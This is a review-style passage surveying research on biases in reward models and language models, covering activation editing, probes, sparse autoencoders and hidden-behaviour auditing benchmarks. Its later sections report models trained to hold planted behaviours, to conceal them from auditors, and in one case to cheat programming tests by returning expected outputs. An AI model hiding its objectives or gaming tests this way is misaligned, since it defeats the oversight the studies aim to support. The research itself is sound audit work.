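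The term $p^{\top}h$ measures how far the activations $h$ point along the direction $p$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove. For example, if $p$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 1, activations of (3, 4) become (0, 4). This removes the length signal, which was in the first number.

The method reduced the biases for length and hedging, and it reduced the effect of option order in three models. In DeBERTa, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. With all three corrections, average accuracy on a general test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for flattery, because weakening the reward for agreeing with a wrong user also weakened the reward for agreeing with a right one. It also did not solve the problem of style.

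Fein and colleagues found most of these biases using only scores, but they needed the activations to correct them. They also knew which biases to look for.

### Finding biases without a list

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tried to remove the need for a list. Their system trains a language model to explain a reward model's scores:

1. The explainer reads two answers to the same question and proposes features that might have earned one of them the higher score.
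2. Another language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores the edited answers. An explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
4. The researchers train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass over those that fail.

The evaluation used 300 new pairs of answers for each of three reward models. For one of these models, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% for GPT-4o when asked directly and 21% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. More than half of the explainer's proposals still failed, so the test in the third step remains essential.

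The system produced six suspected biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. The model seemed to reward padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's details, topics nobody had asked about, assertive phrasing, and precise statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". Fein and colleagues, by contrast, found that other models penalized vague hedging. The difference may be that a number makes the same doubt sound more expert.

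The researchers then created training examples in which the worse answer displayed one of these features, and retrained the reward models on them. On a test of resistance to such misleading features, RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the examples based on the discovered biases added only about 2.5 points. For the other two models, they added about 3.1 and 0.4 points.

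The search was also not fully open-ended, because the explainer's training data included two collections of known reward model biases, which the researchers had added to widen its coverage. All six discoveries concern style or content that any answer could have. With only 50 pairs, the system would probably miss a bias about one religion or dialect, since few of the pairs would mention it.

### Correcting one bias and creating another

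Removing a bias from the scores can make a different one appear in the assistant. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a penalty on length. The researchers trained a small Llama assistant with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the assistant express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

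A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are long and half are short. The long ones have room for caveats, so only 20% of them sound confident, compared with 60% of the short ones. Overall, 40% of the answers sound confident. If a length penalty makes 90% of the answers short, the confident share rises to 56%, even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's scores. If confidence also raises the scores, the share will rise further.

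Developers usually check a bias correction by having the reward model score a fixed set of answers. The paper proves that this test cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training moves the assistant towards answers outside the set, and the new bias appears only in those answers. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to rule out these failures.

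Developers can test a corrected reward model on the answers it would select. They have a language model write many answers to each question, keep the one with the highest score, and measure length, confidence and flattery together in the answers kept. Fein and colleagues did part of this for their length correction, choosing the best of 64 answers. This test takes more work than scoring a fixed collection of answers, but much less than training a new assistant for every correction.

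### From a biased score to a biased assistant

Most of these studies measure only scores. An assistant trained on biased scores need not show the same bias, because the drift penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Developers may also combine several reward signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. A low score for "homosexuals" as a one-word answer matters little if no assistant would give that answer. One-word tests cannot show whether the reward model also gives low scores to ordinary sentences about gay people, which would matter more. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how these scores interact with the rest of training.

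Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, traced a bias from preference labels through reward models to fine-tuned assistants. They had language models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They then corrupted the preference labels by reversing, with a certain probability, each label that favoured the recommendation that went against the gender stereotype. They trained ordinary reward models on these labels, used them to choose the best of several answers, and fine-tuned assistants on the chosen answers.

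The more labels the researchers reversed, the more often the finished assistants followed the stereotype. The assistants also followed stereotypes more often when recommending films, which were not part of the training, so a tester who checked only job recommendations would have underestimated how far the bias had spread. The experiment shows that a bias can pass from votes through a reward model into an assistant. Because the researchers fine-tuned on chosen answers instead of using reinforcement learning, the experiment does not show how much bias would pass through in a typical commercial training run.

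They also tested a reward model that people can read. It scores an answer on 89 criteria drawn from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, such as whether the answer overstates its certainty, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. The reversed labels had little effect on this model. One criterion covers treating people differently because of their gender, but none records which gender benefits, so the model had little way to learn the stereotype.

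When the researchers fitted the weights to the judgements of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight for flattery came out positive, although the constitution that guided those judgements discourages flattery. Anyone reading the weights could see this before training an assistant. Changing the weight to a penalty made the trained assistant less likely to rate a text higher because the user liked it. A readable reward model can still miss a behaviour that its criteria leave out. Language models also score every criterion, so their mistakes affect the result.

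All of this evidence comes from open reward models or ones that researchers built. The Allen Institute for AI has published some of its own, but the large commercial developers keep theirs private. The private models may be less biased, since the companies have more data and staff, or they may have biases that nobody outside has thought to test. Most of the tests that found these biases need only a model's scores, so a company could let an outside evaluator submit texts and receive scores before it trains the assistant, without sharing the weights or the preference data.

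## Studies of a model's internal activations

Fein and colleagues weakened a reward model's preference for long answers by removing one direction from its activations. Researchers have also removed directions for race and gender from assistants' activations. The technique can show whether an attribute that a model has detected in a text affects its decision.

### How an attribute becomes a direction

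A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Mistral 7B, a small open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, so each list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the average point for texts about men differs from the average point for otherwise identical texts about women, the line between the two averages is a direction for gender.

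A researcher can find the direction for gender by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, as Fein and colleagues did for length. She can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. The probe's weights form a direction too. She then either removes the direction, so that every text has the same position along it, or adds more of it, which is called steering.

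With two numbers instead of 4,096, the arithmetic fits on paper. Suppose the average activations are (2, 1) for women and (5, 5) for men. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length 1 is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Multiplying an activation by $u$, number by number, and adding the results gives its position along the direction. The women's average is at 2 and the men's at 7, so the midpoint $m$ is 4.5. The edit moves each activation $h$ to the midpoint:

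$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (u^{\top}h - m)\,u$$

Suppose one résumé produces the activations (3, −1) with a woman's name and (6, 3) with a man's. Their positions along the direction are 1 and 6, and the edit changes both activations to (5.1, 1.8). Later layers then receive the same numbers for both candidates. The edit doesn't change anything the model encodes at right angles to the direction, such as experience. If the model treated the two candidates differently before the edit and treats them alike afterwards, the difference in treatment depended on their positions along the direction.

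Setting $m$ to zero removes the direction completely and gives (2.4, −1.8) for both. Zero lies outside the range between the two averages, so later layers receive an unusual input. In the hiring study described next, this simpler edit left some models unable to give valid answers, and the researchers used the midpoint instead.

### Hiring decisions that looked fair

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had seven models screen 111 real résumés for IT jobs. They varied the name and pronouns to signal that the candidate was a Black or white man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a brief legal reminder to a long statement on fairness. The instructions seemed to work in this simple test.

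The researchers then added details that an employer might include: the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose Black candidates than white ones, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means that they chose white candidates more often. MMLU is a general test of knowledge.

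| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details | Directions removed | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
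| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

The largest average gap was about 12 points, and it reached 15 under one instruction. Every clear gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Meta's text praises varied backgrounds, but the gaps persisted when the researchers deleted those passages. They also appeared when the researchers used a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

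Asking the commercial models for brief reasoning before the decision shrank the racial gap to 4 points or less. It grew again, to between about 5 and 8 points, when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. (Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under that rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the reasoning tests.)

Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined the built-in reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4 for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's identity, and found no mention there either. In one example of this unverbalised bias, the model considered Tamika Williams's long military and government career transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at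 a modern technology company.

### Removing race and gender

For the four open models, the researchers calculated directions for race and gender at every layer, using short invented scenarios from an earlier Anthropic study. They did not use the résumés for this step, so the directions had to work on a kind of text they were not calculated from. The researchers then moved the activations for every token to the midpoint along both directions. Average gaps were usually below 1 point afterward and always below 2.5.

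The edit also worked when nothing in the résumé stated the candidate's race. The researchers removed the names and added membership of a university's alumni network. Gemma 3 12B chose candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, 7.6 points more often than candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A university's name also suggests prestige and region, so this gap could have had other causes. But the edit, which used a direction derived from explicit signals of race, removed the gap and left one of about 2 points in favor of Georgetown and Emory. This is good evidence that the model had been responding to race, and it would have been hard to obtain by comparing answers alone.

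The 2.5-point figure is an average over four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. An employer would use only one instruction, and might therefore find more remaining bias than the average suggests. Each gap was measured on 222 pairs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

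The edit can also change how many candidates get an interview, which the gap does not measure. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Cancelling the advantage alone should have produced a rate between 48% and 59%, so the edit also made the model more lenient. Mistral's rates became equal mostly because its acceptance rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while its rate for white candidates barely moved. In the simple test, where there was little bias to correct, no model's overall acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

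Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing answers. A tester with only a chat window could have pasted in the same careers page and seen the same gap. Access to the activations helped Karvonen and Marks confirm the cause and correct the bias.

### Whether assistant training creates the tilt

Arcuschin and colleagues suspected overcorrection but did not test for it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, studied 29 models across 177 occupations and compared ten base models with the assistants built from them. Assistants chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the matched pairs, training a base model into an assistant made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large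 and the disability penalty about two and a half times as large.

The base models hardly responded to qualifications either, and the same training made the weights on qualifications roughly 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Most of the growth in the race and gender effects may therefore come from assistants responding more strongly to everything in an application. The disability penalty shrank relative to the weights on qualifications.

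Wang and colleagues also measured, layer by layer, how far each attribute tilted Olmo 3 32B towards hiring. By the final layer, assistant training had shifted the effects of race and gender in the candidate's favour and the effect of disability slightly against the candidate. The timing is consistent with this training causing the tilt, but the measurement doesn't identify which training examples are responsible.

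The direction of racial gaps has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.1 points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. A correction tuned to one version could therefore be wrong for the next.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

If a probe can tell a candidate's gender from a model's activations, that shows only that the activations contain this information. Casper and colleagues' proposed test for political flattery had the same weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a complicated probe can even score well by exploiting noise. One way to check for that is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels.

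*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) gives a clear example of a model barely using information in its activations. Robbani asked Mistral 7B to predict how members of 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, would answer questions from American surveys. For some kinds of group, those that gave similar survey answers tended to have similar activations. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their average error. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differed by 11 points in the survey, but changing the age group moved the model's prediction by only 1.7 points.

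Robbani then copied activations from one group's prompt into another's, one layer at a time. If the model relied most on what it represented best, the best-represented groups should have shown the largest effects. Only the effect for combinations of race and political ideology remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests, and the model represented those combinations rather poorly. He ran this test only on Mistral 7B. The model could also hold the same information in several layers, in which case changing one layer would have little effect.

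The choice of layer can also mislead a tester. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model infers its user's expertise. A probe detected the inferred expertise most easily at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. Inserting the same change past the middle of the model recovered most of the effect. A tester who intervened only at layer 8 would have wrongly concluded that the attribute did not affect the output. The experiment covered one model and 28 basic conversations, so how often this happens is unknown.

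*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break one set of activations into features, then ranked the features separately by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answers much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Many of the features that make a probe accurate therefore contribute little to the model's behaviour.

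### Equal decisions with unequal activations

The opposite worry is that a model gives equal answers but contains an association that could affect its answers in other circumstances. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name. The model approved 27.13% of the applicants with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, of which 12 favored the white name and 10 the Black name.

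The average difference between the two groups' activations nevertheless grew from layer to layer, but almost vanished in the last one. The researchers then added a multiple of this difference to the middle layers, which shifted the activations for approved applicants with white names towards those for Black names. Nearly all of the 32 approvals became refusals. Shifting the activations for refused applicants in either direction produced hardly any approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a latent bias that comparing its answers cannot detect.

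The interventions show that a large push can change decisions, but turning nearly all the approvals into refusals took up to 40 times the natural difference. At its natural size, the difference had no net effect on approvals. As a control, the researchers used differences between names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. But these differences were smaller to begin with, so multiplying them by the same factors gave a weaker push. Repeating the control with pushes of equal size would be a fairer test.

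Other models gave different results. In Qwen2.5, steering had the most effect on applicants with Black names, and in Llama 3.1 it produced no reliable flips. Gemma 3 12B also strongly favoured Black candidates in the hiring test that included Meta's details, so a push towards refusal in the mortgage task does not show which group the model would favour in a different task.

### Whom models treat as competent

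Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, define implicit bias as a bias that a model encodes in its internal mechanisms but does not directly express in its answers to natural tasks. They looked for it in models' estimates of a user's expertise. They argue that a model should consider the user's profession and education, but that race, gender and income should make no difference once the profession and education are known.

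The researchers built an expertise direction from two sets of sentences, one with statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and the other with statements like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They took it from a middle layer of three small open models (layer 10 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B and layer 13 in Llama 3 8B). Then they asked 2,000 questions about 20 occupations and added a description of the user. The expertise score, which is the position along this direction, was higher for users who worked in the relevant field than for those who didn't, and higher for adults than for children, so it behaved roughly as intended.

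Steering confirmed that the direction can influence behaviour. Adding it made answers to the occupational questions harder to read, and removing some of it made them simpler. The effect also carried over to the résumés that Karvonen and Marks had used:

| Model | Hired, less expertise | Hired, unchanged | Hired, more expertise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
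| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The expertise direction does not fully explain the model's hiring decisions, though. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, and the model seemed to respond more to signs of adaptability and teamwork.

The evidence that demographics shift these scores is weaker. Fuentes and Mueller report that Gemma 2 2B gave Black and white users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while the reading level of its answers hardly varied by race. But they also report, elsewhere in the paper, no significant differences by race or gender. In the hiring task, neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly between groups. For Gemma 2 2B, the average scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. Income had a clearer effect, but that effect was not hidden, because it also showed in the reading level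 of the answers.

A real difference in scores between two groups may still be too small to matter. Suppose steering raises a score by 10 and the hiring rate by 25 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, a difference of 0.16 between the groups would change the hiring rate by 0.4 percentage points. To establish a hidden bias that matters, a researcher would need to shift the score by the same amount that a change of race or gender does, and measure the effect on decisions.

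### Searching for named concepts

All of these directions began with a concept that somebody had chosen. A group from MIT and the University of California San Diego has made this kind of search quick enough to run for hundreds of concepts. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes the work, which appeared in *Science* in February 2026. An earlier version by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), *Aggregate and conquer*, explains the method:

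1. The researchers collect prompts that express a concept and prompts that do not, about 100 of each in the example that MIT News gives.
2. At each layer, they train a predictor to tell the two sets apart from the activations. Unlike a linear probe, it can learn curved boundaries.
3. They calculate which changes in the activations alter the prediction most. If $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the gradient of the predictor $f$ at example $i$, meaning the direction in which its output rises fastest, they compute
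$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$
4. They retrain the predictor with more emphasis on the directions that stand out in $M$, and repeat. The strongest direction in the final $M$ becomes the concept's direction at that layer.
5. They combine the layers to detect the concept in new text, or add the directions to the activations to steer the model.

This method used a small Llama model's activations to identify false statements in one standard collection with 93.8% accuracy, while GPT-4o reached 65.2% when asked to judge the same texts. Most of that accuracy comes from the activations rather than the method, because ordinary logistic regression across the same layers reached 93.5%. The follow-up paper *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) also includes simpler options such as the difference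 of means.

The *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, places and personas. Examples included a fear of marriage, a fondness for Boston and a conspiracy theorist. None of the concepts was a bias for or against a demographic group, so the study has not yet shown that its method finds such biases. Strengthening the conspiracy theorist concept made a model explain a famous photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. This shows that the model can write in this style, which it presumably learned from people's writing, but not that it tends to do so in ordinary use.

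Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, compares the method to fishing with bait for one species, and unsupervised searches to using a big net. The targeted method takes fewer resources when the tester knows which bias to look for, but a tester who looked only for race and gender bias would have missed the disability penalty.

### Features without names

The usual tool for finding unknown concepts is a sparse autoencoder. Movva and colleagues used one on embeddings of answers to find patterns in preference votes, and researchers can apply the same tool to a model's activations. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovering unknown concepts in activations, including ones that bias a model's output, though it concedes that they may be worse than simpler methods at acting on known concepts.

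Sparse autoencoders can also miss concepts that a model represents. Tripathy and Buckmann applied them to four layers of the model whose mortgage decisions they had flipped, and found no feature that clearly stood for race. The information may have been spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. A feature's label can also be wrong. If it is based on the texts that activate the feature most, it may describe when the feature is active but not how the feature affects the answer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines this problem. A labeled feature therefore needs to be tested with an intervention, as a probe does.

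Karvonen and Marks tried to use such features to predict bias before it appeared in any answer. In the simple hiring test, where models' decisions seemed fair, they ranked features by their estimated influence on the choice between yes and no. Models with more race and gender features near the top tended to show larger gaps once the prompts became realistic. This kind of prediction is close to what a developer would want before release. But they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. They present the work as a lead for further research. Trials with planted biases measure better how well such tools perform.

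### Who can look inside before release

The developer can run all of these tests on any version of a model, including the base model, before anyone outside uses it. Finding a direction in the activations takes a few hundred texts and no retraining. Removing it permanently requires applying the edit to every token the finished product processes and checking what else changes.

Outsiders can study a model's activations only after its developer publishes the weights, but that may still be before the public uses a product built on the model. A bank that plans to build a mortgage assistant on Gemma can examine the model for months before its first customer applies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not let customers read or alter the activations of GPT-4o or Claude, so a bank using either model would have to rely on realistic paired tests or on whatever the developer chooses to report.

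## Experiments with deliberately planted biases

Nobody has a complete list of a model's natural biases to check a detection method against. A bank that finds three biases in its mortgage assistant, for example, cannot tell how many others it missed. Researchers get around this by training a known bias into a model and asking someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. They can then count misses as well as successes, and test several methods on the same bias.

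Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early trial of this kind, an "auditing game", in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They taught a model about errors in reward models, trained it to exploit some of those errors, and gave it to four teams who knew nothing about this training. Three teams found the planted objective, using the model's answers, its training data and a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team, the only one without access to the weights and training data, did not find it. This fits the claim that such access helps, but one failed team is weak evidence.

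### How AuditBench works

A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't look for it again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model as the investigator. The benchmark consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and expressing scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. Some of the behaviours appear in most answers, while others appear only with certain topics or users. None of the 14 concerns race, gender or dialect.

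The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which researchers had observed it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers used either a milder or a stronger form of further training to make them less likely to admit it. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of concealment training gave 56 models.

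The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and give it standing instructions, and in most trials it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviours that the target might have. Another model then checked whether any of the ten matched the planted one. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each target, or 896 times for each tool. The investigator did not have the list of 14 planted behaviours; if it had, naming ten at random would have succeeded 71% of the time.

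### What each tool added

Three of the tools changed how the investigator could prompt the target:

- **Text completion:** The target continues a piece of raw text with no conversation around it.
- **User sampling:** The target writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
- **Prefilling:** The investigator writes the opening words of an answer and the target carries on from there.

Each also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the investigator receives all the results.

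Five other tools worked on the target's activations. Two steered the target, one towards honesty and the other towards answers in which a model admits a hidden behaviour. The third was a sparse autoencoder. The fourth, the logit lens, translates the activations of a middle layer into the words the model favours at that point. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a separate language model trained to describe activations in plain English.

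| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it examines | Result across the models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | Generated text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | Generated text | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | Generated text | 51.6% |
| The same three, unscaffolded | Generated text | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Answers | 30.9% |
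| Activation oracle | Activations | Beat chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering towards admissions | Activations | Beat chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Little benefit |
| Logit lens | Activations | Little benefit |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used only text that the target had written, so looking inside a model does not always find more. Tools that look inside the model did help with some targets. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the rate was about 34% with or without them. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, concludes in its summary that these tools help mainly on easier targets.

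The outside tools also worked less well on harder targets. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% on those with the stronger kind. The benchmark has equal numbers of each type of model, so the method's overall success rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on models that learned from demonstrations. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger concealment training, the investigator often did worse with extra tools of either kind than with chat alone.

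How the researchers planted the behaviours may explain much of this difference. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well produce another such document when given raw text to continue. A model that picks up a bias from preference votes or ordinary web pages has not been trained on such documents, so the 31% may be a better guide to natural biases than the 58%.

### Evidence that the investigator failed to use

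Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' outputs separately from the investigator's success. They gave each output to a model that knew the planted behaviour and asked it whether the output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test made little difference to the investigator, or even hurt its performance. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap (an agent is a model that chooses its own next steps) and give three reasons for it.

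One reason is that the investigator underused good tools. It typically tried user sampling only five to ten times before going back to ordinary questions. When it could prefill answers, it often supplied words the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding solved this by automatically generating many varied prompts, which is why the same techniques gained about 17 to 23 percentage points with a helper model.

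Tools could also distract the investigator. Under honesty steering, targets often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed false leads. Petri's transcripts had mixed effects. With them, the investigator recognised targets that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it recognised targets with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone, because it relied on the transcripts instead of exploring.

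The third reason is that evidence is easier to recognise when you already know the answer. One target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a relevant clue. The investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating.

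A good clue helped the investigator find the hidden behaviour in two cases. In the first, the document-trained model with the milder concealment training was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator never identified this with chat alone, but did so in 3 of 16 runs with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and all 16 with scaffolded user sampling. In the second, the target gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic. None of the inside tools helped, but when the target wrote messages as a user, it invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator compared how the target treated users from different companies, in effect a paired-input test, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and all 16 on another.

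### How much access the best tools needed

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling all require control over the exact text that goes into the model, which a chat window usually doesn't offer, so the AuditBench results don't show that the public can find hidden biases as well as developers can. The benchmark's closest condition to public access was chat alone, at 35.5%, and even that let auditors write standing instructions. Casper and colleagues' argument for giving auditors more access than a chat window therefore still holds, although the most useful extra access in this test was to raw text rather than to activations.

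The investigator was a small model, which is another reason for caution. A stronger model might make better use of a sparse autoencoder's clues, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. But a stronger model would probably also ask better questions in ordinary chat, so it is hard to predict which kind of tool would gain more.

Outside tools, despite their high scores elsewhere, did poorly in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which describes models with a planted loyalty to one party that showed only under narrow conditions. Neither fixed tests nor automated conversations distinguished these models from ordinary ones until the auditors learned which party the models favoured, and even then detection rose only modestly. Human reviewers confirmed that the loyal behaviour had never appeared in the automated conversations,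 so better grading of those conversations would not have revealed it. The experiment shows how outside tests can fail, but inside tools might have failed too.

### When a model's explanation is missing or wrong

A tester who can't see inside a model can still ask it why it made a decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools that examine a model's internals add when its explanation is good and when it isn't. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a particular car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten details. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give confident explanations based on details that the rule ignored.

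The investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on new cases. In some trials it also saw the output of one tool. The researchers obtained an explanation by prefilling the decision and the word "because" and letting the model continue. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| What the investigator saw | Models with correct explanations | Models with no explanation training | Models with false explanations |
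|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and the logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool that examines its internals when the explanation was correct. When the explanation was missing or false, relevance patching helped most. It estimates how much each detail in the input contributed to the decision, and added about 4 to 5 percentage points. A simpler tool of the same family added about 3. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens added almost nothing, mainly because their outputs reflected which details were in the input but barely showed which ones affected the decision. Linear probes have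 the same weakness.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any inside tool can add. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees the decisions and the explanation, and $A_W$ its accuracy when it also sees the tool's output $W$. Then

$$0 \le A_W - A \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about a new decision beyond the new case itself, the earlier decisions and the explanation. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no inside tool can improve on it. A gain of 5 percentage points requires an $I$ of at least 0.005 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The formula describes an ideal predictor, so a real investigator may gain less, as the tool-to-agent gap shows.

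In *Pando*, the best tools for looking inside a model had a modest advantage when explanations were missing or false, as they are with unverbalised biases. The test favoured these tools because its inputs listed the ten details by name, whereas a bias in real use may depend on something nobody has labelled.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases closer to those that worry hospitals and banks. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B so that a patient's identity affected their answers to medical exam questions. One group of versions diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. An investigating model then examined 163 versions, with or without a tool for looking inside them, and another model scored its conclusion about each from 1 to 5.

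The investigator found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three inside tools (honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and a refined logit lens) improved its scores for race, but honesty steering lowered its average score for age by 0.21. With outside access alone, the investigator did much better on models whose written reasoning cited the patient's identity. The correlation between its scores and these citations was 0.79, which agrees with what *Pando* found, that outside testing is strongest when a model states its reasons. However, the investigator had a considerable advantage because it began with ten answers that displayed the bias. A developer testing a model before release must first find such examples.

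Wang, Bau and Wallace also retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* by a gentler method, because the original training had damaged their general ability to converse. The logit lens tended to improve more at recovering a model's rule when the model regained more of this ability. The poor results of the logit lens may therefore be partly due to the damage.

### Training a model to describe its own bias

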